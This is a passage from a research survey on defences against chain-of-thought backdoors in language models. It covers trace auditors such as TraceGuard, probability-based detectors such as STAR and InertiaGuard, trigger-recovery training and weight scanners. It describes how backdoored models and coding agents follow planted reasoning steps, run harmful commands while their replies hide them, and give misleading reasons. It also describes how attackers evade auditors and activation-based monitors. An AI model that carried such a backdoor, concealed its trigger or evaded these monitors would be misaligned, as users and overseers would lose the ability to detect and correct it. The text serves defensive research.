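| Questions | GPT-4: detected | GPT-4: false alarms | Gemini: detected | Gemini: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
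| MMLU (broad exam) | 86% | 19% | 87% | 26% |
| CSQA (commonsense) | 92% | 16% | 72% | 24% |
| ARC (school science) | 95% | 3% | 87% | 6% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 91% | 57% | 81% | 77% |

Asking GPT-4 to explain its answers without the worked example detected no more than 15% of attacks, so the example matters. But the method is close to useless on algebra, especially with Gemini, where it flags questions without the trigger almost as often as questions with it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak maths. A model that gives one answer immediately and a different one after working through the problem looks backdoored even if nobody has tampered with it.

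They suggest ignoring changed answers and checking only whether the steps contradict the final answer. This would miss more attacks, but in the missed cases the reasoning has usually led the model back to the right answer, so a user who accepts the new answer is not harmed.

### When the planted step supports the wrong answer

BadChain is a harder test because its planted step agrees with the wrong answer. With GPT-4o, Li and colleagues detected 77% of BadChain-style attacks on GSM8K and 52% on Letter. With Gemini, they detected 67% and 38%. The false alarm rate was at most 1%, possibly because the models already wrote out their working for these questions and so were less likely to change their answers.

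Later tests of the method gave mixed results. When Truong and Le applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, BadChain-style attacks still succeeded on 60% to 64% of questions, compared with 87% to 90% without a defence. Park and colleagues adapted the method to give a confidence score and set the false alarm rate at 5%. With Llama 3 8B, the adapted version detected 97% of attacks on GSM8K but only 17% on StrategyQA. With the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, it detected 100% on GSM8K and 98% on StrategyQA.

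A stronger model is probably better at noticing that a step has no justification, which would explain the difference between the two Llama models. Model strength doesn't explain the poor result on GPT-OSS-20B, which is good at reasoning. The teams implemented the method differently, and those differences may matter more than the choice of model.

### Thought Purity: rewarding the model for flagging bad steps

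Chain-of-Scrutiny leaves the suspect model unchanged. In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to flag planted steps as it writes.

They first built BadChain-style examples and labelled them with a warning before the reasoning and a pair of markers around the planted step. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for giving a correct answer in the right format with a suitable number of steps, and for warning the user and marking the harmful text. A separate program could delete the text the model had marked.

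BadChain was the only attack in the tests. To measure recovery, Xue and colleagues defined a cure rate, the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores:

cure rate = (accuracy with defence − accuracy under attack) / (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack)

On GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 76.95% of problems normally and 49.28% under attack. After the training, it solved 52.92% under attack. It therefore regained 3.64 of the 27.67 percentage points lost to the attack, a cure rate of about 13%.

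That was one of the better results. Across two reasoning models and four sets of questions, cure rates ranged from 1% to 14%. After the training, Qwen3 8B still answered only 4% of the Letter questions correctly under attack, compared with 75% without the attack. The share of responses giving the attacker's exact answer fell by less than 10% in seven of the eight cases and by 40% in the other. An ordinary Llama model did somewhat better, with cure rates up to 29%.

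The models also rarely produced a fully clean response. Some warned that the question might be compromised but still followed the planted step. The method is therefore far from the "comprehensive defense mechanism" described in the paper.

Its control experiment may be more useful than the defence. Rewarding only correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to ignore a planted rule. When the researchers trained reasoning models this way, the models became less accurate under attack in seven of eight cases. Qwen3's accuracy on GSM8K under attack, for example, fell from 22% to 15%.

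### Critical-CoT: learning from examples of refusal

*Critical-CoT*, from April 2026, also trains the protected model, with far better results. Truong and Le gave a clean model poisoned prompts along with an instruction to look for tampering. The clean model wrote responses that identified the trigger, rejected the extra step and answered the question normally. They then trained the protected model to give the same responses without the instruction. Half of the training data was clean, to discourage false alarms.

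A second stage of training used pairs of responses. For a poisoned prompt, the model learned to prefer the response that rejected the planted step over the one that followed it. For a clean prompt, it learned to prefer a normal answer over one that raised a false alarm.

Both stages were necessary. On GPT-OSS-20B, the first stage alone found 93% of the planted steps but also flagged 13.4% of clean questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. The second stage alone found only 24% of the planted steps. Together they found 99%, with a 1% false alarm rate and 91.7% accuracy.

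The next table compares defences against BadChain-style prompts on the same model, using GSM8K. Shuffle and Shuffle++ are the scrambling methods from the original BadChain study, and ONION is the filter that removes unlikely words.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Further training on clean data | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| Shuffle | 32.6% | 68.7% |
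| Shuffle++ | 2.2% | 31.6% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| ONION | 64.8% | 87.9% |
| Critical-CoT | 0.4% | 91.7% |

Truong and Le also tested backdoors that an attacker had trained into the model. After repair, attack success fell from between 84% and 99% to below 1%. GPT-OSS still solved only 72% of triggered GSM8K problems, mostly because the poisoning had already reduced its accuracy on clean problems to 74%.

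These results are strong, but the test was fairly narrow. Although the triggers were new to the protected model, they belonged to the same broad types as those in its training data, such as odd symbols and unusual phrases. The planted steps were also of familiar kinds, either multiplying the answer by a number or moving to the next letter. Training on maths alone still let the model identify 93% to 97% of the planted steps in multiple-choice questions, so it wasn't simply memorising one kind of step.

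The paper acknowledges that it did not investigate triggers based on a topic or an intention, and argues that existing attacks mostly use explicit ones. DarkMind is an important exception because its trigger is latent, so a model trained to look for strange phrases in the question would not find it.

### TraceGuard: a separate auditor

Thought Purity and Critical-CoT both rely on a model to catch its own bad steps, even though that model may already be compromised. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, March 2026, revised by September) instead uses a separate model that the defender controls. Several of the same researchers had also developed DarkMind.

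The auditor is small enough to run on the defender's own hardware, so confidential traces don't have to go to an outside company. It reads the question, the trace and the answer, then works in this order:

1. It labels each step as supported or unsupported.
2. It identifies the first unsupported step, which the researchers call the point of fracture.
3. It gives a verdict of benign or backdoored.

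A supported step must be correct in itself and rely only on the question and earlier supported steps. A step that builds on an unsupported one is therefore unsupported, even if its arithmetic is correct.

Guo and colleagues sort attacks into three families. In the fallacy family, the trace contains an operation or rule that the question doesn't justify, as in BadChain. In the latent family, a hidden condition switches the model to a different way of reasoning, as in DarkMind. In the post-hoc family, the model generates reasoning to justify a predetermined answer, or draws a conclusion that its steps don't support.

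### The first training stage and a mistake it missed

In the first stage, the researchers trained the auditor on 4,000 traces in which every step had a label and a short explanation. They constructed the attack traces for the study instead of collecting them from backdoored models. Two other models checked the explanations, and the researchers then reviewed some of the results by hand. Planted rules tend to appear late in a trace and post-hoc arguments early, so the researchers spread the first bad step across early, middle and late positions to keep the auditor from learning to guess from a step's position.

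This stage taught the auditor the format of an audit but left it easy to mislead. One trace that it wrongly accepted concerned a simple problem: Lizette has 813 stamps, which is 125 more than Minerva has, so how many does Minerva have? The correct answer is 813 − 125 = 688. With M for Minerva's stamps, the corrupted trace went as follows:

| Step | Correct label | First-stage auditor |
|---|---|---|
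| 1. Lizette has 813 stamps | Supported | Supported |
| 2. 813 = M + 125 | Supported | Supported |
| 3. M = 813 + 125 | Unsupported | Supported |
| 4. M = 938 | Unsupported | Supported |

Step 3 turns a subtraction into an addition. Step 4 adds correctly, since 813 + 125 is 938, but its result is wrong because it relies on step 3. Checking each line separately would therefore catch only the mistake in step 3, and checking only the arithmetic would miss both. Putting the answer back into step 2 exposes the problem, because 938 + 125 is 1,063, not 813.

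The researchers analysed which words had influenced the auditor and found that a reassuring phrase in step 3 had outweighed the wrong sign, because the auditor had partly learned to judge steps by whether they were worded like good reasoning.

### The second stage and its four rewards

The second stage corrects this with a similar kind of reinforcement learning to R-CoT's. Each audit's score is a weighted sum of four rewards:

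R = w₁ · format + w₂ · verdict + w₃ · steps + w₄ · consistency

The auditor gets the format reward for labelling every step and ending with a verdict in the required layout. It gets the verdict reward for reaching the right conclusion, with a larger penalty for missing an attack than for a false alarm. The consistency reward requires the verdict to match the labels, so the auditor can't get it by flagging a step and then calling the trace benign.

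The step reward had twice the weight of each of the others. It is

steps = a · (bad steps found) − b · (bad steps missed) − c · (good steps flagged)

With a, b and c all set to 1, an audit of the stamp problem that flags steps 3 and 4 earns 2. An audit that flags only step 4 earns 1 − 1 = 0, even though its verdict of "backdoored" is right. Flagging nothing earns −2, and flagging steps 2, 3 and 4 earns 2 − 1 = 1. The auditor therefore scores higher by finding the actual fault than by being suspicious in general.

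The second stage lowered the false alarm rate from 9.1% to 7.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 auditor and from 22.3% to 14.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. It also raised the Qwen3 auditor's detection rate for post-hoc attacks from 90.8% to 95.7%. In the stamp problem, the auditor's decision now depended mainly on the relation between the two numbers, which is reassuring but is only one example.

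### The test on 4,100 traces

Guo and colleagues tested the auditors on 4,100 new traces. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. It is unusually strict because a correct verdict counts only if the auditor also labelled every step correctly.

| Auditor | Latent | Fallacy | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 32.2 | 42.2 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 50.7 | 69.1 | 60.8 |
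| GPT-OSS-20B with adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny | 76.4 | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3 4B with TraceGuard training | 91.0 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with TraceGuard training | 96.2 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with detailed instructions | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

The paper emphasises that a trained 4-billion-parameter auditor far outperformed an untrained model five times its size. However, the larger model is a weak baseline. Qwen3, the model used to make the auditor, beat it even before training, and the larger model's own scores roughly doubled when it followed the Chain-of-Scrutiny procedure. Comparing Qwen3 before and after training is a fairer measure of what the training achieved, and the improvement was still 25 to 40 points.

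Strict scoring may also make the untrained models look worse than they are in practice. If an auditor labels each step correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets every label right in only 70% of seven-step traces. At 99% per step, that rises to 93%. GPT-OSS-20B scored between 74 and 78 on individual steps before any training, so it often flagged a problem without labeling every step correctly.

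GPT-5.6 Terra, a large commercial model, scored above 99 on every family with instructions alone. Familiarity may explain part of its lead, because the researchers used the same model to write traces in at least one of their other experiments. Even so, a strong general model evidently doesn't need special training for this task, so the best arguments for TraceGuard are privacy and cost.

Speed is a weaker reason to use the small auditors than it first appears. They began to respond 14 to 22 times sooner than the commercial model, but a user has to wait for the whole audit. On a mid-range server card, the Qwen3 auditor produced text slightly more slowly than the commercial service.

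### New attacks, new subjects and rewritten traces

TraceGuard transferred well to kinds of attack it hadn't seen. A Qwen3 auditor trained only on latent attacks and benign traces scored 93.1 on the fallacy family and 93.9 on the post-hoc family, just over a point below the fully trained version. The researchers take this as evidence that the auditor learns to recognize unsupported steps in general. However, the same construction process produced all three families, so a shared style may have helped.

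Detection transferred much less well to new subjects. After training on commonsense questions alone, the Qwen3 auditor scored 97.5 on that subject, 89.5 on arithmetic and only 48.5 on symbolic puzzles. Scores also depended on which model wrote the traces. An auditor trained on one model's traces scored 82.5 on new traces from that model and 72.4 on traces from an unfamiliar model.

These results make the constructed traces a serious limitation. The test traces were also shorter and tidier than those of a modern reasoning model. TraceGuard's 7% false alarm rate might rise considerably on longer traces with harmless digressions. Foerster and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often flagged clean traces of this kind.

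Guo and colleagues also had another model rewrite corrupted traces up to 20 times to get them past the auditor. The model saw only the auditor's verdict after each rewrite. Before the rewriting, both the trained and untrained auditors had labelled these traces perfectly. Training the Qwen3 auditor cut the attack's success rate from 80% of attempts to 27%.

In another test, an attacker with access to the auditor's internals added optimised text to the end of a trace and succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The rewriting attack did far better with much less access, so the low success rate probably reflects a poorly suited attack more than a secure auditor.

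### Using the model's probabilities

An auditor that reads a trace can fall for confident wording. Two detectors from 2026 instead examine the probabilities behind the words.

*STAR*, from January, looks for tokens that only the prompt could explain. For each token in the trace, Park and colleagues compare Q, its probability given the prompt and the trace so far, with P, its probability given the trace alone. They then keep a running total g, which can't fall below zero:

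new g = max(0, old g + log(Q/P) − 2)

The detector raises an alarm when the total, g, exceeds 8.5. Suppose a token in a planted step has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it. The ratio is 900, and its logarithm is about 6.8. The formula subtracts 2, so this token adds 4.8 to g, and two such tokens in a row set off the alarm. A routine word that is equally likely with or without the prompt lowers g by 2. Numbers copied from a benign question can also score highly, which is presumably why the formula subtracts a constant.

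With two 8-billion-parameter models and a 5% false alarm rate, STAR detected more than 99% of BadChain attacks on each of five sets of questions. It was less reliable with Llama 3.3 70B, where detection fell to 41% on the Letter questions with the meaningless trigger.

The researchers also tested an attacker who distorts the beginning of the trace, and concluded that evading the detector spoils the attack. This was usually true, but with Qwen3 32B on StrategyQA, the attack became slightly more successful and STAR detected only 25% of cases. STAR requires token probabilities, and its developers haven't tested it on backdoors learned in training.

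Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, studied backdoor attacks on models that reason about images. In these attacks, a visual trigger makes the model abandon its earlier reasoning partway through the trace. This can look like ordinary self-correction, so an auditor can't treat every "wait" as a sign of an attack.

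Their October 2026 detector, InertiaGuard, follows how strongly the model believes in each answer. At the end of every sentence, it asks the model to answer immediately and records the probability of each option. It then calculates

belief inertia = H − B

for every stretch of the trace. H is the model's total uncertainty about its next words, and B measures how far its belief in the answers has moved. The researchers found that honest changes of mind usually come with a good deal of uncertainty, whereas a backdoor can overturn a confident answer with text that the model writes almost automatically.

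For example, a model might first give one answer a probability of 98% and another 2%, then reverse them. The change in belief, B in the formula, is about 3.7. If the model's word choices were uncertain during the reversal, H might be 8 and the belief inertia 4.3. If it reproduced a learned passage, H might be 0.5 and the inertia −3.2. InertiaGuard flags a trace if its lowest inertia falls below a threshold set using 50 clean traces. To reduce false alarms, it checks only stretches containing a word that the model would have predicted quite differently without the image.

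Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. InertiaGuard detected 97% of successful attacks on the kinds of questions the attacks had targeted and about 90% on two other sets. A monitor that was given the image and judged whether the trace supported the answer did nearly as well on the targeted kinds of questions, but on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, it detected only 9% to 57%, compared with 87% to 95% for InertiaGuard.

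The researchers then designed attacks to evade InertiaGuard. The most successful attack spread the change in the model's belief over several smaller shifts, but InertiaGuard still caught 78% of those cases. It was less reliable on questions without fixed answer options, where the model's belief is harder to measure. Like STAR, it requires access to the model's probabilities, so the company running a model could use it but an ordinary customer usually couldn't.

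### When the reasoning reads as clean

Some backdoored models write reasoning that looks clean and then give the attacker's answer. An obvious defense is to check that the answer follows from the reasoning, which is also the idea behind Chain-of-Scrutiny. If the last line of working is 27 × 2 = 54 and the model answers 45, even a simple program can detect the mismatch.

*MirageBackdoor* (2026) reports that the check works well on maths but considerably less well on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, where several lines of argument can be plausible. The check also produces false alarms and takes extra computing. TraceGuard's score of 95.0 on the post-hoc family suggests that training can help an auditor recognise a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning, at least in constructed traces.

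Attacks like BadChain can pass this check, so a defender also needs to examine the steps. On a maths problem, if every step is right and the answer follows from them, the answer is right, whatever happened inside the model. Passing both checks does not give the same assurance about a recommendation. A model trained by the Thought-Transfer attack could give accurate reasons for choosing a particular VPN, even though equally good reasons might have supported a competitor.

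## Finding the trigger itself: self-reports and scans of the model

A trace auditor looks for a bad step, so it can miss a backdoor whose trace reads as clean. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can block it or train the model to ignore it. Researchers have looked for triggers in what models write about themselves and in their weights and internal activity.

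### Models that mention their trigger

In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models to behave badly only when a trigger was in the prompt. The training examples contained no reasoning, but the researchers let the models reason again during testing. Many of the reasoning traces named the trigger as the reason for the bad answer, though nobody had trained the models to mention it. Other traces gave an innocent-sounding reason or left the trigger out.

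In a closer study of Qwen3-32B, members of the same group trained the model to give openly harmful advice when the prompt contained the name of a certain country. When the trigger worked, the trace often included the claim that the country's name meant the user wanted the harmful option. One trace included the right trigger but contained the false explanation that fraud might be acceptable in that country, which has little corruption.

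A model that has just chosen a bad answer might attribute it to any odd detail in the prompt. To test this, the researchers trained one copy to respond to the country and another to respond to a year, then put both triggers in the same prompt. Each copy mostly discussed its own trigger. A smaller distilled DeepSeek model failed this test, so the ability may depend on a model's size or training.

The model named the trigger in its traces less often when the training data contained subtly bad medical advice. That data included misleading explanations, which may have taught the model to give misleading reasons.

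These traces are useful to a monitor that reads a model's reasoning while the model is in use. They are much less useful for testing a model before release, because the trigger appears in the trace only after someone has included it in a prompt. The training also did nothing to discourage the models from mentioning the trigger. An attacker could do so by adding innocent-looking reasoning to the training examples.

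### Training a model to guess its own trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to get a model to name a trigger that isn't in the prompt. This is difficult because the model has learned that the trigger leads to bad behaviour, and models often fail to learn such a link in reverse. They first reversed the training examples, so that the model saw a response and had to produce the question. This barely helped. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, two models scored only 0.02 and 0.04 for overlap with the true trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

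They then added reinforcement learning. The model reads a request that it should refuse, or some other request relevant to the attack, and guesses what trigger might change its behaviour. The researchers add the guess to ten such requests and give them to a frozen copy of the model. The reward is

R = (E + E · L) / 2

where E is the share of requests on which the guess causes the bad behaviour and L is a score for brevity. L is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens. A one-token guess that works on eight of the ten requests therefore earns 0.8, and a 20-token guess that works equally well earns about 0.6. A guess that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

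Few guesses worked at first, so the researchers saved promising ones and reused them in later rounds. For four of the five backdoors they tested, the average reward then jumped from near zero within a short stretch of training. The overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00.

The lower scores can understate how well the model recovered a trigger. In one case, the trigger was a character repeated ten times, and the model recovered only five repetitions, which were enough to activate the backdoor. The recovered triggers also helped remove or block the backdoors. After Shen and colleagues retrained one model to refuse harmful requests that contained the recovered triggers, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%. A separate filter that searched prompts for recovered triggers was 95.6% accurate on average.

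Shen and colleagues call this ability "backdoor self-awareness". The name seems to overstate it, since the model is rewarded for guesses that work and much of the process may be ordinary search. The defender also can't calculate E without knowing what kind of harm to look for. The first step reuses the poisoned training data. A company that suspects a customer of tampering with its data would have that data, but someone who downloaded a finished model usually wouldn't.

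Any phrase that causes bad behaviour earns a high reward, whether or not an attacker planted it. In the test on insecure code, the model found several natural phrases that produced vulnerable programs but weren't the trigger. Training a clean model the same way might turn up similar phrases, so a high reward alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

### Traces that name the trigger because of their training

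In two studies from 2026, the trace reliably acknowledged the trigger because the researchers had written the acknowledgement into the training data.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied how further fine-tuning affects a backdoor. They trained Qwen3-8B agents to write a fixed phrase signalling that they had recognised the trigger, such as an announcement that a special location had been detected, before taking a harmful action. The researchers could then count how often the agents recognised a trigger separately from how often they acted on it.

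The defender in this study doesn't know the original trigger. They plant a second backdoor with their own trigger, then train the model to stop responding to it, hoping that this will remove the original backdoor too. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Some of the others survived or weakened, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new action. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all the remaining original backdoors.

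In one version of the removal step, the researchers trained agents to name the defender's trigger and then decline the harmful task. The agents still wrote the recognition phrase every time but almost never took the harmful action. The phrase is therefore evidence that the model has noticed a trigger, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor still works.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents built on two Qwen3.5 models. The trigger was in text the agent read while working, such as a file, and made the agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. In the poisoned examples, the trace mentioned the trigger before the command and recorded afterwards that the command had been sent. The final reply could still describe only the requested task, so a user who didn't read the trace or the list of commands might notice nothing.

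The researchers then removed the acknowledgements from the poisoned examples and trained the models again. The table shows how often the attack worked.

| Model | Tasks | With acknowledgements | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Familiar kinds | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | New code projects | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9 billion parameters | Familiar kinds | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| 9 billion parameters | New code projects | 84.1% | 0.0% |

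This is encouraging for anyone who monitors traces, because if an attack needs the model to write about its trigger, the monitor can look for that text. But the larger model still carried out the attack on most familiar tasks without acknowledging the trigger. Syros and colleagues suggest that bigger models may not need to acknowledge it, and that training in gradual stages might teach a model to act on a trigger without mentioning it. They cite earlier work in which poisoned models gave the attacker's output after a harmless-looking trace.

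Neither study shows that a real attacker's model would reveal its trigger. Huang and colleagues added the phrase to make their measurements easier, and an attacker would have no reason to include it. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* does have a reason to include an acknowledgement, but the experiment compared only an open one with none. A disguised acknowledgement, such as a remark that the project needs a routine setup step, might work just as well and would be much harder to recognise. The models in *Thought Crime* are better evidence because they mentioned their triggers without being trained to, though they hadn't been trained to hide them either.

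### A scanner that searches for memorised triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal. Three of its developers later worked on *Kerkoporta*. The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text, including poisoned examples. It has four steps:

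1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes training examples, some with the trigger in them.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and ranks them by their effects on the model.
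4. It tests the ten highest-ranked candidates on other prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The ranking in step 3 uses a score in which lower numbers are more suspicious:

score = γA + δH + ζP

A is the average attention from the prompt's words to the candidate. H measures the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, with a penalty for candidates that merely make it stop or repeat itself. P is the log-probability that the model still assigns to its normal reply, scaled for vocabulary size. The Greek letters are fixed weights. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, predicts its next words with little uncertainty and becomes much less likely to give its normal reply.

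For backdoors with a fixed output, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. The answers should differ from one another, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean models. In the five cases it missed, the trigger either was dropped in step 2 or didn't rank in the top ten in step 3. The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code. It often needed only part of a trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

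These are good results for a method that requires no training, but the models tested were similar. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same fixed reply, and differed mainly in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since zero false alarms out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. In a public library of models, where backdoors are presumably rare, most flagged models would be clean even if the false alarm rate were only 5%.

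Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a closed service. The scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that an owner planted to identify a model. These could include ownership marks such as R-CoT's.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for this memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of it.

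### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Haselhorst and colleagues explain that the probes that detected misbehaviour in Anthropic's sleeper agents were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples, and that their makers didn't need to know the trigger. But such a probe reacts when the model is about to misbehave, so it can warn of misbehaviour during use but can't by itself find a trigger that nobody has entered.

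*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined how a trigger produces its effect in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed string. It mainly used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. A defender who finds a feature that responds to the trigger therefore can't assume that turning it off will disable the backdoor.

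Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a backdoored model's activations with those of the clean model it came from. The backdoor made a 360-million-parameter model write insecure database code when the prompt contained a certain year. Kumar trained one autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations and another on both sets of activations together. The first autoencoder's best feature was active on 25% of triggered prompts and on no other prompts. The second autoencoder found almost no sign of the backdoor.

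The 25% figure was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that he chose the best feature by checking which prompts had the trigger. A defender wouldn't have those labels, and so wouldn't know which of the thousands of features mattered.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

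Haselhorst and colleagues also compare two models, but their method needs no labels. The defender takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for prompts where their internal activity still differs.

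For a prompt x, one version of the difference score is

s(x) = sum over all layers of (1 − cos(a, b))

where a and b are the activity of the two models at that layer, pictured as arrows, and cos(a, b) is 1 when they point the same way. If the anchor matches the suspect perfectly, the score is zero.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which matched the trigger exactly. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Someone who ranked the groups by score and saw both of these near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

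The method scored real triggers higher than similar harmless prompts in all eight backdoored models. It helps most when the trigger has a meaning, because related prompts then score highly too. A meaningless string has no related prompts, so a defender who doesn't already have the string is unlikely to find it this way.

The output is a ranking, and some group will come first even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top groups suggest a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real search.

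They then trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activity close to the anchor's. This hid the backdoor but also weakened it, and at the strongest setting its success rate fell from 100% to 13%. A milder setting left it working 48% of the time and moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 31st. An attacker might accept the lower success rate, since few people would read 31 groups with equal care. The researchers tested this on only one backdoor.

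### Triggers that appear only in the reasoning

All these methods were developed mainly for triggers in the text that a model reads. A latent trigger, such as the addition step that makes a DarkMind assistant double its answer, appears only after the model starts reasoning.

| Method | What the defender needs | Main triggers tested | What a latent trigger would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading traces for a mention | Traces from triggered responses | Words or dates in the prompt | A trace that names a step in its own working as the cause |
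| Training the model to guess | Weights, training data and the harmful effect | Fixed strings in the prompt | Testing guesses inside the trace |
| Microsoft scanner | Weights | Fixed strings in the prompt | Testing candidates inside the trace |
| Probes | Internal activity during use | Fixed strings or dates in the prompt | Reading activity throughout the trace |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights and a clean model | Strings and topics in the prompt | Comparing the models throughout the trace |

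DarkMind's rule is in the assistant's hidden instructions, so scanning the weights wouldn't find it. Weight scans are useful when someone has trained such a rule into the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on nine reasoning models and caught seven, but the trigger was still in the prompt. In step 3, they skipped the text that the models wrote while thinking because it was too repetitive to help with the search. In principle, a defender could insert each candidate trigger into a half-finished trace and measure what follows. This might find a memorised phrase, but it would be less suited to a trigger like "any addition", which can take many forms and may never recur as the same string.

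Activation-matched fine-tuning has a similar gap. It scores the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Haselhorst and colleagues found that models that misbehave several tokens into a reply still stand out at that last prompt token, perhaps because they have already begun to prepare the response. The researchers don't know whether this holds for behaviour that emerges much later, and they didn't test any models with long reasoning traces.

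Probes seem the easiest to adapt, since they can read every token as the model writes it. But a feature that responds to addition is normal in any model that can do arithmetic. The defender would have to find the abnormal link between the addition and the doubling that follows, and *LLM Forensics* found that detecting a trigger and controlling the response can involve different features. TraceGuard doesn't need to find that link because it looks for the unjustified doubling in the text, but it can't identify which earlier step triggered the doubling.
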